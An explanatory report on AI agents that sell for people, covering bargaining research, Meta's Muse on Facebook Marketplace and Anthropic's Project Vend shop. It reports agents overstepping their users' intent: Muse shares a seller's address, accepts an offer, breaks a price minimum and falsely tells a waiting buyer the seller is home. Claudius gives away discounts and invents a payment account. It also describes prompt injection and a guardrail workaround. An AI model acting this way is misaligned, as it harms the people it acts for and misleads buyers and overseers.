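# AI agents that sell for people on online marketplaces: low offers, pressure and oversight

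## How an AI agent sells for someone, and what a price floor is

A seller agent is an AI system that answers buyers, negotiates or closes sales for somebody else. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Other software lets the model read the seller's messages and send its own. The person or firm the agent acts for is its principal. Private people can use such agents on consumer-to-consumer marketplaces, where they sell to one another, such as Facebook Marketplace, eBay, Craigslist, or Xianyu in China. Meta, which owns Facebook, reports more than 3.5 million new Marketplace listings a day in the United States and Canada.

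Much of the work in such a sale is exchanging messages, and people want to hand it over because much of it is dull. But an agent can accept too little for the item, promise it to two buyers or give a stranger the seller's home address, and the seller is the first to be harmed. How much of a sale a person can safely leave to an agent depends on which steps the agent carries out and what stops it when it makes a mistake.

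### One sale, step by step

Suppose that someone buys a used coffee grinder for $50, means to resell it, and puts an agent in charge. (The grinder is invented; it will also serve for the arithmetic below.)

The agent first creates a listing, using the seller's photographs and text to write a description and choose the publicly displayed asking price. Meta's listing tool does this from photographs and suggests a price based on similar items nearby, but photographs don't show what the seller paid. The asking price also affects bargaining. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020) reports that eBay sellers who asked for round hundreds drew first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers at nearby prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis think a round price signals that the seller wants to sell quickly.

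Buyers then ask whether the item is still available, whether the burrs are worn, and where to pick it up. The agent reads each question and the listing and decides which facts to give. Even without naming a price, it can do harm by vouching for a condition it knows nothing about or by giving out a street address.

A buyer then makes an offer, say $45. On eBay, the offer can be a number entered in a form. In an open chat, it may be a question like "Would you take 45 if I came tonight?", which the agent has to recognise as an offer before it can compare it with what the seller would accept. The agent can accept, decline, make a counteroffer or ask the seller.

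Before making a counter-offer, the agent should read its whole conversation with the buyer and its conversations with other buyers. The buyer can accept any price the agent names, so a careless counter-offer can lose the seller as much money as a careless acceptance.

Once an offer is accepted, the haggling ends and the agent has to turn the other buyers away. If it promises the grinder to a second person, it has overcommitted. The handover then happens by post or in person. For a pickup, the agent needs facts that no chat contains, such as whether the seller is home at nine, and it can send a stranger to the seller's door. Finally, the buyer leaves a rating, which attaches to the seller's account. Meta now puts an AI-written summary that includes seller ratings at the top of the Marketplace profile, where the next buyer will see it.

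### How much the agent does alone

Products differ in how many of these steps they carry out unattended. Some only draft replies, so a bad draft does no harm unless the seller sends it. eBay offers a tool of this kind in the United States and Britain. According to Chain Store Age's *eBay streamlines selling with new suite of tools*, it sends nothing automatically, and the seller reviews, edits or dismisses each suggestion. According to eBay's own description, *Reply to buyer messages faster than ever with AI Responses*, the tool drafts replies only about item details and shipping, not about pricing or offers.

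The auto-replies that Meta added to Marketplace in March 2026 are the simplest kind of selling agent that acts without the seller. When a buyer asks whether an item is available, Meta AI drafts and sends an answer based on the listing's description, availability, pickup location and price. Sellers can enable, preview and edit these replies while creating the listing, so the human check comes before any buyer has written. Meta's description doesn't mention haggling. The most likely fault is stale information. If the seller promises the grinder to a neighbour and forgets to update the listing, the tool will tell the next buyer that it's still available. The replies can also share whatever the seller entered as the pickup location with anyone who asks about the item.

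An agent has more freedom when it negotiates within limits. The seller sets the lowest acceptable price, and perhaps other conditions, and the agent makes and answers offers within them. It may or may not check with the seller before accepting. A limit written in the model's instructions works only as long as the model follows it. A hard limit is one that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so the model cannot waive it. eBay's option to automatically decline offers below a chosen price works this way, without a language model.

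An agent with full authority to close a deal makes, counters and accepts offers itself, and the person it acts for learns of the deal afterwards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave agents this authority over its employees' belongings in an experiment called Project Deal. The agents closed deals without human approval, according to Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces*.

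A seller cannot tell from the word "agent" which of these arrangements a product offers. Amazon introduced a seller agent in September 2026 that runs continuously, but the functions Bensinger described for Reuters are things like price monitoring and alerts about falling ratings, and do not include haggling. The scope of a seller's permission can also be unclear. A seller who tells an agent to "handle" a listing may mean that it should do the talking, while the agent proceeds as if she had given a standing permission, an approval given once that covers every later action of the same kind. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes permission for a task from approval of each action in its account of Meta's Muse, an assistant that, according to one user, agreed to a sale and a pickup in September 2026 without his approval.

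### Asking price, price floor and cost floor

A seller agent that haggles needs at least two numbers besides the asking price. The price floor is the lowest price the seller has authorised. The cost floor is the price that just covers the item's cost, the shipping and the platform's fee. The agent commits a floor violation if it offers or agrees to a price below the floor it was given.

The cost floor takes a little algebra, because the fee depends on the price. If the buyer pays P in total and the platform keeps a share f of it, the seller receives (1 − f) × P. She breaks even when that equals what she paid for the item plus what she pays to ship it. Hence:

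cost floor = (item cost + shipping) / (1 − fee rate)

Suppose shipping the grinder costs $10 and the fee is 14 percent. That rate is assumed but realistic. HustleGotReal's *eBay final value fees by category* (2026), a software vendor's reference page, estimates the fees on a $100 sale at $14.00 in most categories on eBay's American site. That estimate includes a flat charge per order, so the effective rate is somewhat higher on cheap items. With a 14 percent fee, the cost floor is $60 / 0.86, or $69.77.

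Now a buyer offers $65. The grinder and its postage cost the seller $60. If she accepts, the platform takes $9.10 and leaves her $55.90, so she loses $4.10 instead of making $5. A seller who remembers the fee can still set her price too low by adding 14 percent to her costs. That gives $68.40, which also loses money because the platform takes 14 percent of the sale price, not of her costs.

| Buyer pays | Fee at 14% | Left after fee and $60 of costs |
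|---|---|---|
| $65.00 | $9.10 | −$4.10 |
| $68.40 | $9.58 | −$1.18 |
| $69.77 | $9.77 | $0.00 |
| $75.00 | $10.50 | +$4.50 |
| $90.00 | $12.60 | +$17.40 |

Sales tax raises the floor a little further. eBay's *Understanding selling fees* explains that the company calculates its fee on the total amount of the sale, including shipping and sales tax. With an 8 percent tax, the grinder's cost floor rises to $70.69, although the seller never receives the tax money.

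The seller chooses the price floor, which can be above or below the cost floor. A seller in no hurry might set it at $75, while someone moving house on Friday might set it at $40 and gladly take the loss. An agent can therefore fail in two ways. If the floor is $75 and the agent agrees to $72, it has disobeyed the seller but still made her $1.92. If she carelessly set the floor at $60 and the agent agrees to $65, it has obeyed her but lost her $4.10. A test has to count both price floor violations and losses to catch both failures.

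For household goods, "item cost" is best taken as what the item is still worth to the seller, either in use or as another buyer's offer. The money she paid for a lamp six years ago is gone whether or not she sells it now. For a local pickup with no fee or postage, the cost floor is what the lamp is still worth to her.

Both sides gain from a sale at any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. If the buyer would pay up to $85 for the grinder, any total between $69.77 and $85 leaves both better off than no sale, and haggling decides how they split the $15.23 difference. The floor therefore has to stay secret, because a buyer who learns that the agent may go down to $75 has little reason to offer more. Yet the agent may need to see that number while it chats with the buyer.

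### How people haggle

A low-ball offer is an opening offer far below the asking price, made to lower the price throughout the negotiation. Buyers also use high-pressure tactics to win concessions. These include urgency (the buyer claims to be outside with cash and leaving in five minutes), persistence, emotional appeals, false authority, and threats, such as a bad rating. Human sellers face all of these too, so an agent's record means little without some idea of how well people handle them.

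The largest body of evidence on that comes from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer propose a price below the one listed. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) analysed 88.4 million American listings from mid-2012 to mid-2013 with asking prices up to $1,000, which led to about 25 million negotiations. At the time, each side could make up to three offers, and each offer expired after 48 hours.

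Buyers on eBay opened at 61 percent of the asking price on average, and the most common opening offer was exactly half, so a half-price offer is ordinary there. Opening offers had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so an offer near 40 percent is low for eBay but not extreme.

Sellers accepted 33 percent of first offers, declined 40 percent and countered 27 percent. After a refusal the buyer came back with another offer 37 percent of the time. Most talks were short, with 1.66 offers on average, and 45 percent ended in a deal. The abstract of the published article, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, likewise puts immediate agreement at one third. (The summary by Backus and Tadelis has 17 percent instead, but the offer counts in the working paper work out at 33.)

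When the two sides agreed, the price averaged 73 percent of the asking price. For a grinder listed at $90, that is about $65, which is below the cost floor. A seller who expects the average discount and wants to break even would have to ask about $96. The 73 percent average leaves out every negotiation that failed, so the gap between 61 and 73 percent is not what the typical seller gains.

Bargainers on eBay also favor the midpoint between the last two offers. About 7 percent of offers fell exactly on it, and Backus and colleagues estimate that these were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than their generosity alone would predict. They were even accepted more often than offers slightly more generous to the other side. This habit makes a very low opening offer effective, because the offer pulls the midpoint down. With an asking price of $90, an opening offer of $60 puts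 the midpoint at $75, while an offer of $30 puts it at $60, well under the cost floor. Backus and Tadelis likewise conclude that a bargainer would do well to set extreme reference points.

An agent that never lowers its price will protect its floor partly by losing sales, and a fair test has to count those lost sales too. In negotiations where the buyer had made a second offer and the seller then gave a final answer, sellers who accepted had been lowering their price by about $13 an offer, while sellers who declined had been lowering it by less than $6. The comparison is rough because the sellers who declined had more expensive items, at around $200 compared with $120.

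When people bargain, their words affect the outcome as well as their offers. eBay's German site began letting bargainers attach messages to their offers in May 2016, on desktop before mobile. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) used this natural experiment in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* to estimate that messages cut the rate of failed talks by 14 percent among those who used them because of the change.

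All this describes people on one platform more than a decade ago, who bargained through a form that limited the number of rounds. Facebook Marketplace uses open chat, where a buyer can keep making offers. The only firm conclusion for agents is that accepting a low first offer does not by itself show a weakness specific to machines, because it is normal human behaviour.

### Why a language model may give way

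There are reasons to expect such a weakness all the same. They are hypotheses, and each predicts a different pattern of failure.

Training may be one reason agents give in to buyers. Developers train these models to be agreeable. People rate sample answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters tend to like obliging answers, but a good seller has to refuse, sometimes refusing the same person several times. If training is the cause, an agent is likely to yield to persistence or a sad story that contains no new information about the item or the market, even when its instructions clearly state the price floor.

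Another possible explanation is the way a model receives text. The seller's instructions, the listing and the buyer's messages all reach it in a single stream. Markers show who wrote what, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but commands and content are not strictly separated as they are in a well-built database. So a buyer can write that marketplace support has lowered the minimum to $40 and that the agent must now confirm the sale, and the model may take this as an order. This is called prompt injection, which means that a model wrongly treats text from another party as an instruction. A human seller might believe the same message, but would at least know that it came from the buyer. If this hypothesis is right, messages that imitate authority or the format of instructions should succeed where ordinary haggling fails.

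The remaining suspected cause is poor record-keeping. A language model has no ledger unless someone builds one for it. It may never have been given the cost of the grinder, it may leave out the fee, and if each buyer has a separate conversation, it may have no record in one that it promised the item in another. Retail Dive reports that eBay has begun to give human sellers some of these records, through a cost-tracking tool and a feature that gathers a seller's negotiations in one place. If poor records are the cause, mistakes should increase with the number of buyers and items, even when nobody applies pressure, and should decrease when the agent gets a calculator and a list of its promises. Those tools would do little if the agent's only problem were that it is too accommodating.

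## Meta's Muse on Facebook Marketplace, September 2026

Meta's Marketplace auto-replies only answer questions about a listing. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, can also haggle and arrange the handover. People give it jobs by text message. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Selling is only one of its jobs, alongside others such as sorting email and booking travel, but Meta advertises it and promises "selling a car for more" as one benefit.

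Meta first offered Muse only in the United States, with a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. By early October, people had downloaded it 5 million times from Apple's App Store, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sure, use Meta's Muse bot to help with your chores* (2026). That opinion column criticizes Meta for not explaining how Muse would get a higher price for a car.

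Most of what the press has reported about Muse as a seller comes from one man, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. He let Muse handle his Marketplace listings in late September as an experiment. One sale ended with a stranger waiting outside his building at night, and in another Muse apparently offered a price $100 below his minimum.

### The keyboard sale

Robb listed a Logitech MX Keys Mini, a compact keyboard, for CA$15. He told the Associated Press that he hoped Muse would spare him the bargaining (Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*). He gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and asked it to handle inquiries, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

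Muse needed the seller's permission to message buyers. He could allow this once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026) explains that the replies this permission covered followed a template that included the address he had entered.

A buyer then made what Robb called a low-ball offer, and Muse accepted it. The buyer learned from the chat where to collect the keyboard. He answered that he would try to come that night and would send a message before he set out. Robb was away and knew nothing about the deal. NDTV Profit gives the times from the screenshots that Robb posted:

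| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | The buyer says he will come between 8 and 10 pm | Screenshot of the chat |
| 9:15 pm | The buyer reaches the building, waits and sends several messages | Muse's report to Robb |
| 9:27 pm | The reply "Yep I'm here!" goes out from Robb's account | Muse's report to Robb |
| 9:38 pm | The buyer leaves, and gives Robb a negative rating | Muse's report to Robb |

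The buyer had sent a photograph of the entrance. He waited 23 minutes in all, including 11 after he was falsely told that Robb was there. EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, which reviewed messages from the exchange, reports a consistent figure of about 20 minutes.

Muse next apologized to the buyer in Robb's name for the delay and offered to complete the sale on another day. Only then did it tell Robb what had happened, according to SMARTmania. Muse had made up the apology, since Robb didn't know that anybody had been waiting. The offer of another day was also a new promise that Robb had not approved.

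Robb told Muse never to do this again and to check with him before agreeing to a pickup. He and the buyer later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer bought something else from him. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps but told the Associated Press that he would consider reconnecting it.

The keyboard was listed at CA$15, so Robb lost at most that much in revenue. Neither NDTV Profit nor the Associated Press gives the price that Muse accepted or mentions a price floor, so it is unclear whether Muse violated an instruction about price or only made a bad deal. A half-price offer would have been ordinary on eBay.

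The other losses don't depend on the price of the item. A stranger now knew where Robb lived, and Robb's account carried a negative rating. The buyer had made a useless trip. Robb pointed out that the same thing could have happened to someone more vulnerable.

### What the evidence supports

The strongest evidence is Robb's screenshots of the listing, part of the chat and the message in which Muse reported the failed pickup. Robb chose which ones to publish, but the Guardian also saw messages from the exchange, and Meta has not disputed in any of these reports that the deal and the visit took place. NDTV Profit notes that neither the screenshots nor Robb's first account independently explains how the agent came to share the address and agree to the deal.

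In his first posts, on 27 September, Robb complained that Muse had given out his address and made a deal without his approval. After reviewing the activity with Meta's staff, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" himself. That detail weakens his complaint, so he had little reason to make it up. He still says he expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. No log can prove that, but it was a natural expectation given that the permission was for sending messages.

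Muse's own report reads like an admission of fault. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address* quotes its comment on the false assurance: "That's a bad look, and it made the no-show worse". The report is useful for establishing what happened and when, because someone can compare it with the messages in the chat. It is weak evidence about causes, because a language model asked why it did something writes a plausible explanation that need not match the process that produced the behaviour.

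Meta made much the same point about Muse in another dispute that autumn. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, found that Muse had content from his private messages although, by his account, he had never given it access. When he asked how, Muse replied that it was syncing notifications from his computer. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, rejected that answer as inaccurate and said Muse cannot read messages unless the user completes several permission steps. The published accounts don't settle whether Muse gave Aten a false explanation of its own behaviour, as Singleton's account implies, or read his messages without permission.

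Singleton said that Meta's review of the keyboard case had found "no breach of privacy controls". This fits Robb's account that he typed in the address himself and allowed Muse to send replies without asking him, and that the replies contained the address. Meta and Robb agree on most of the facts but differ on whether a person who presses "Allow Always" for messages has also agreed to sell at a given price and to receive a visitor. According to Robb, Meta promised to make the prompt clearer, which suggests that its staff also saw how a user could misread it.

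The buyer's side got less attention. He could not reliably tell from the chat which messages came from a person and which came from software. "Yep I'm here!" is persuasive because a person who writes it would know where he is. Robb proposed labeling such replies "Sent By Muse". Whatever disclosure the law may require, a label would have given the buyer a reason to doubt the message and perhaps ring the bell or go home. It would not have stopped Muse from accepting the offer or giving out the address.

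### A price $100 below the minimum

The Associated Press story describes a second case, more directly about price. Robb had set a minimum for another item he was selling through Muse, but Muse "seemingly suggested" that he would accept $100 less. When the Associated Press asked about this, Meta acknowledged the agent's error and made no further comment.

This was a floor violation even if no sale followed. The story doesn't identify the item, the minimum or the currency, so it's impossible to tell whether $100 was a tenth of the price or half of it. It also doesn't describe what the buyer had written, so it's unclear whether Muse went below the minimum because the buyer persisted or because it lost track of the number.

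Here Robb had stated a price limit, and Meta admitted that the agent got it wrong, so a broad permission doesn't explain this failure. In the keyboard sale, Muse arguably stayed within what Robb had allowed, which was more than he realised. A better-worded prompt would help with that problem but wouldn't prevent the pricing error.

The second case also casts doubt on how Robb and Muse settled the first. After Robb told Muse to check with him before any pickup, it replied that it would confirm none without his clear approval. As far as Robb's screenshots show, that promise was only text in a conversation, with no hard limit behind it, and Muse also failed to keep to the minimum he had stated. Muse proposed changing the automatic replies so that they would no longer claim Robb was home without confirmation. That fix would be more dependable if ordinary software made the check.

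Both errors happened to one user, who tests technology for a living and publicises what he finds. They show that Muse can make such mistakes in ordinary use, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because Meta has not published how many Marketplace sales Muse has handled or how many went wrong.

### What Muse's safeguards check

As a protection, Meta runs each user's Muse on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres with its own browser. Other people's agents cannot reach this machine, which keeps one user's data away from another's agent but does not affect what Muse tells a buyer.

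A second AI agent, the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. According to Axios, Muse proposes an action and the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can let Muse read from a service but not write to it. They can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

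Muse also stores passwords and payment details separately from the model. The software enters them when needed, so the model can log in without access to the password. Muse can pay for purchases with a single-use card number. It also keeps a record that the user can read of what it has done and what it plans to do.

Meta held Muse back in April to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said that the extra work had brought it to "the minimum bar" for release, and that nobody could rule out mistakes. The Reuters report, which TechCentral carried on 9 September, also describes internal posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse that week. One reported that an agent had worked around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos after a request to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Another had asked Muse to watch for tickets, and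 found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without alerting anyone. Meta did not respond to Reuters about these incidents. They involved a test version, but the second resembles the keyboard sale because the user learned too late that the agent had failed.

Meta has not published the log of Robb's sale, so this reconstruction is based on how Meta describes the system and what Robb says he learned in the review. The buyer asks where to collect the keyboard, and Muse drafts a reply with the address from the template. The Sentinel checks the reply against the permissions that the user has granted and finds one for Marketplace messages that never expires. It therefore has no reason to block the reply or ask the user about it, and the reply goes out. If this reconstruction is right, the Sentinel worked as designed, because it can catch an action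 that exceeds a permission but can't detect that a permission is broader than the user intended.

The Sentinel may not have checked offers against Robb's minimum price. Meta describes it as enforcing permissions, such as whether Muse may send messages in a given app, but doesn't mention limits on the terms of a deal. If Robb's minimum was only an instruction to Muse, the Sentinel would have handled a message offering $100 less like any other permitted Marketplace reply.

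Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* sets out a framework for limiting the harm from prompt injection, including the theft of private data and actions the agent is forced to take on a user's behalf. It draws on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send messages out. An agent that sells on Marketplace has all three, because it knows the seller's address, any stranger can write to it and it writes back. Robb's buyer, however, asked an ordinary question, and the agent gave him the address because it had permission to. The buyer used no trick, and nothing suggests that he meant any harm.

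### One permission for every kind of message

Meta asks users to approve certain types of action, such as sending an email or making a purchase. This works well for purchases because payment happens in a separate step, the checkout, where software can stop and show the user the price, whatever the agent has written beforehand.

A sale agreed in a chat has no such step. The software delivers "The burrs are in good shape" and "OK, $65 works" in the same way, as text sent to a buyer, but they are very different for the seller because the second agrees to a price. The table sorts the messages an agent might send while selling the coffee grinder by what happens if they are wrong.

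| Message | What it does | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The burrs are in good shape" | Describes the item | The seller can correct it before the sale |
| "OK, $65 works" | Accepts a price | The seller loses money or breaks her word |
| "It's 12 Elm Street" | Reveals the address | Nobody can make the buyer forget it |
| "Come by at eight" | Makes an appointment | The buyer makes a useless trip |
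| "Yep I'm here!" | Reports where the seller is | The buyer waits for nobody |

Robb's single permission apparently covered every row. He thought he was delegating the first kind of message, and perhaps some haggling, and would still decide on price and pickup himself. A permission that treated these kinds of message differently would let the agent describe the item freely but require it to ask before accepting a price, giving out an address or making an appointment.

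The address is the easiest to protect because it is fixed text. Meta already lets Muse use passwords that the model cannot see. Software could hold a pickup address in the same way and insert it only after the seller has approved a buyer. Until then, the agent could name a neighbourhood or nearby landmark, which is enough for a buyer to decide whether the trip is worthwhile.

Recognising an agreed price is harder, because buyers and sellers can word an agreement in many ways, and another AI model that screens their messages will miss some. A price form like eBay's avoids this problem because the price is entered as a number, which software can hold back until the seller confirms it.

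Even if Robb had agreed in the afternoon to an evening pickup, "Yep I'm here!" would not have been safe to send, because he might have gone out since and Muse had no way to tell where he was at 9:27 pm. It should have asked him or told the buyer that it was waiting for an answer. If a seller doesn't see a prompt in time, the agent has to leave the pickup unconfirmed until the seller replies, because asking protects nobody if silence counts as consent.

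### How often to ask

One objection to requiring approval for everything is that the seller might as well answer the messages herself. Robb had turned to Muse to avoid the bargaining. The choice between granting permission once and always made this worse, because permission for one message would have done little for someone who expected dozens. A user who wanted any benefit from the agent therefore had a strong reason to pick "always".

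Another problem with frequent prompts is that people who must approve every small action start to approve without reading. Meta's executives acknowledged this to Axios at the launch and said it can undermine safety. They had therefore designed Muse to ask about sensitive actions but let lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. Axios reports no figures on how often users approve without reading.

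Robb's case is a different kind of failure because he gave his permission at the beginning, before repeated prompts could have tired him. He read the choice but misjudged how much it covered. If he had chosen to approve each message, he might well have become careless by the tenth reply, and the template would eventually have put his address into one of them. More prompts of the same kind would then have given him more chances to make the same mistake.

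The burden of approvals on the seller depends mostly on what she is asked to approve. Suppose six people ask about the grinder and each sends five messages. If the agent needs approval for every reply, the seller gets 30 prompts and must read both sides of every conversation. If it asks only when a buyer is ready to commit, she may get two or three. One prompt can then contain the whole deal, such as a sale to this buyer for $72, at your address, at eight tonight. She can judge that at a glance, but if she is asked for permission to "send messages", she knows almost nothing about what she is agreeing to.

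Waiting for the seller's approval can lose a sale, because a buyer who wants to come at once may go elsewhere while the seller is in a meeting. For a CA$15 keyboard, that is a small loss compared with an unexpected visitor. A trader who ships hundreds of cheap items by post may reasonably prefer speed, since she has no visitors and can absorb a few bad sales. When the agent should ask therefore depends on the sale, and sharing an address or arranging a meeting in person calls for approval even at prices where haggling alone would not.

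Critics of Muse would prefer to watch the agent while it works. The Los Angeles Times column objects that it keeps working after the user has closed the app and reports back when it chooses. Meta provides a complete record of the agent's actions, but that doesn't answer the objection, because Robb could have read every message later and the buyer would still have had his address. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compared using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and told the Associated Press that the risk depends on which keys one hands over. Revoking a permission doesn't take back information the agent has already shared.

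### Changes since October

On 20 October, EconoTimes, citing Robb, still described the clearer Marketplace prompt as a change Meta intended to make. In November, Meta opened Muse to adults in Britain and published a fuller account of its permissions. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) doesn't mention Marketplace, so it doesn't show whether Meta has made the promised change.

Under the British rules, users must approve every purchase. For other tasks, they can let Muse act without asking, choose how long that permission lasts and withdraw it at any time. They can also set how often Muse checks in and see a list of every permission they have given. Someone selling a single item could let the agent answer buyers for just a weekend, but a time limit would not have helped Robb, whose trouble began within a day.

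Meta adds that each approval covers only what the user approved. By Meta's reading, that was already true of the keyboard sale, where the user approved messages and those messages contained everything else. The rule for purchases would be the better model for selling because it attaches the approval to the deal itself, but Meta describes no equivalent rule for users who ask Muse to sell something.

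## Anthropic's Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper and persistent customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with Anthropic employees as the customers. The companies called the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. The experiment comes closer than two mistakes by one user's Muse to showing how an agent copes when many people press it for concessions week after week.

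Project Vend was a shop rather than a consumer-to-consumer marketplace. Claudius bought stock in quantity, displayed prices at a checkout and repeatedly served the same colleagues, whereas a private seller usually sells one item to a stranger. The experiment is still relevant to private sellers because the agent handled real goods and money, and people tried hard to persuade it to give them up.

### How the shop worked

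The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's first account of the experiment, reports that Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

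The published part of Claudius's instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This part included no minimum price or rule about discounts, so Claudius could sell below the cost floor without committing a floor violation. In effect, the first phase tested whether a model told only to make money would work out for itself when to stop lowering its prices.

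### Cheap cubes and discount codes

One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and a run of orders for metal objects followed. Claudius quoted prices without first checking what the items would cost, so it priced some below cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius had set the low price itself, so customers didn't have to haggle to cause this loss.

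Persuasion caused other losses. Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other people then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. That discount removes the whole margin from anything priced a third above cost, such as an item bought for $3 and priced at $4.

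An employee pointed out that the staff discount was odd, and Claudius agreed. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

Like Muse's promise to Matt Robb to ask before any pickup, Claudius's plan was only text, and nothing in the checkout stopped it from issuing another discount code. Anthropic doesn't explain whether Claudius lost track of the plan or customers persuaded it to drop it, though it lists learning and memory among the substantial problems of this phase. Either way, an agent's agreement to do better is weak evidence of how it will act a week later, so a seller shouldn't rely on it much.

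Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant other requests, such as those for discounts. This matches the first explanation given earlier for why a language model may give way. Learning to refuse dangerous requests gives a model no obvious reason to refuse a discount, which is legal and friendly.

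Eagerness to please doesn't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, it said only that it would keep the request in mind, though taking the order would have pleased the customer. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 1 April it claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Muse's "Yep I'm here!" was a similar false claim of physical presence.

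The shop lost money over the month. Anthropic's own verdict was that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

### The second phase, change by change

In the project's second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop open and overhauled the agent's working conditions. They did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. Anthropic's December account of this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes the changes below.

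| Change | Purpose | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, instead of 3.7 | Better general ability | No separate estimate |
| Stock records that always show what each item cost | Fewer sales at a loss | No separate estimate |
| Customer records | Keep track of customers, orders and deliveries | No separate estimate |
| A web browser and deeper search | Check prices and delivery times | Helped a lot |
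| Payment links | Collect the money before ordering | No separate estimate |
| Compulsory checks before quoting | Realistic prices and delivery times | Among the most effective changes |
| Better prompts | Fewer unwise discounts | Helped |
| A supervising agent | Pressure to perform, fewer giveaways | Not much help, perhaps a hindrance |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Leave Claudius to sell food and drink | More successful than the supervisor |

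Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. When customers dealt in good faith, Claudius now found the goods, priced them to make a profit and completed the sales.

The compulsory checks made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Earlier, it had quoted low prices and optimistic dates without checking. Its quotes then became higher and its waiting times longer. The check has to come before the agent names a figure, because the customer can hold it to that figure afterwards. A private seller's agent could similarly be required to look up an item's cost and work out the cost floor before sending a buyer any price.

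These improvements fit the suspicion that poor record-keeping causes some bad sales, but they don't prove it, because the newer models arrived in the same period and Anthropic kept adjusting the system. It didn't run a second shop with the old model and the new records, or the reverse, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic also acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because they pushed less.

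Throughout the project, Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to go to a person before each purchase. This human check limited what the shop could spend but not how low it could set its prices. Anthropic's September 2026 blueprint for retailers' agents has a similar limit. The agent makes suggestions about stock, prices and marketing but doesn't complete purchases, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers ahead of holiday shopping season*.

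### A second agent as supervisor

One obvious way to keep an AI agent from giving too much away is to have a second AI model check it. Anthropic named its supervising agent Seymour Cash and made it the shop's chief executive. Seymour Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a separate chat channel.

After Anthropic introduced Seymour, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many.

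Concessions also shifted from discounts to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. A 25 percent discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5 and a full refund costs it $20, so one extra refund cancels the saving from avoiding four such discounts. Some of the refunds may have been deserved, and Anthropic doesn't give the totals needed to calculate the net effect. It guesses that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour.

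In one message, Seymour told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval and that nothing could sell at a margin under 50 percent. If that means half of the selling price, the shop had to charge at least twice what it had paid for each item, and even a 25 percent discount would have left at least a third of the reduced price as margin. Enforcing the rule would have prevented every loss on stock, but it was only an instruction in a chat between two language models, and Seymour, which was responsible for applying it, regularly granted exceptions.

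Anthropic says the result was disappointing because both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. They also distracted each other. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence", until more forceful prompts stopped this. Clothius, the merchandise agent, had no authority over Claudius and helped more, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work between them.

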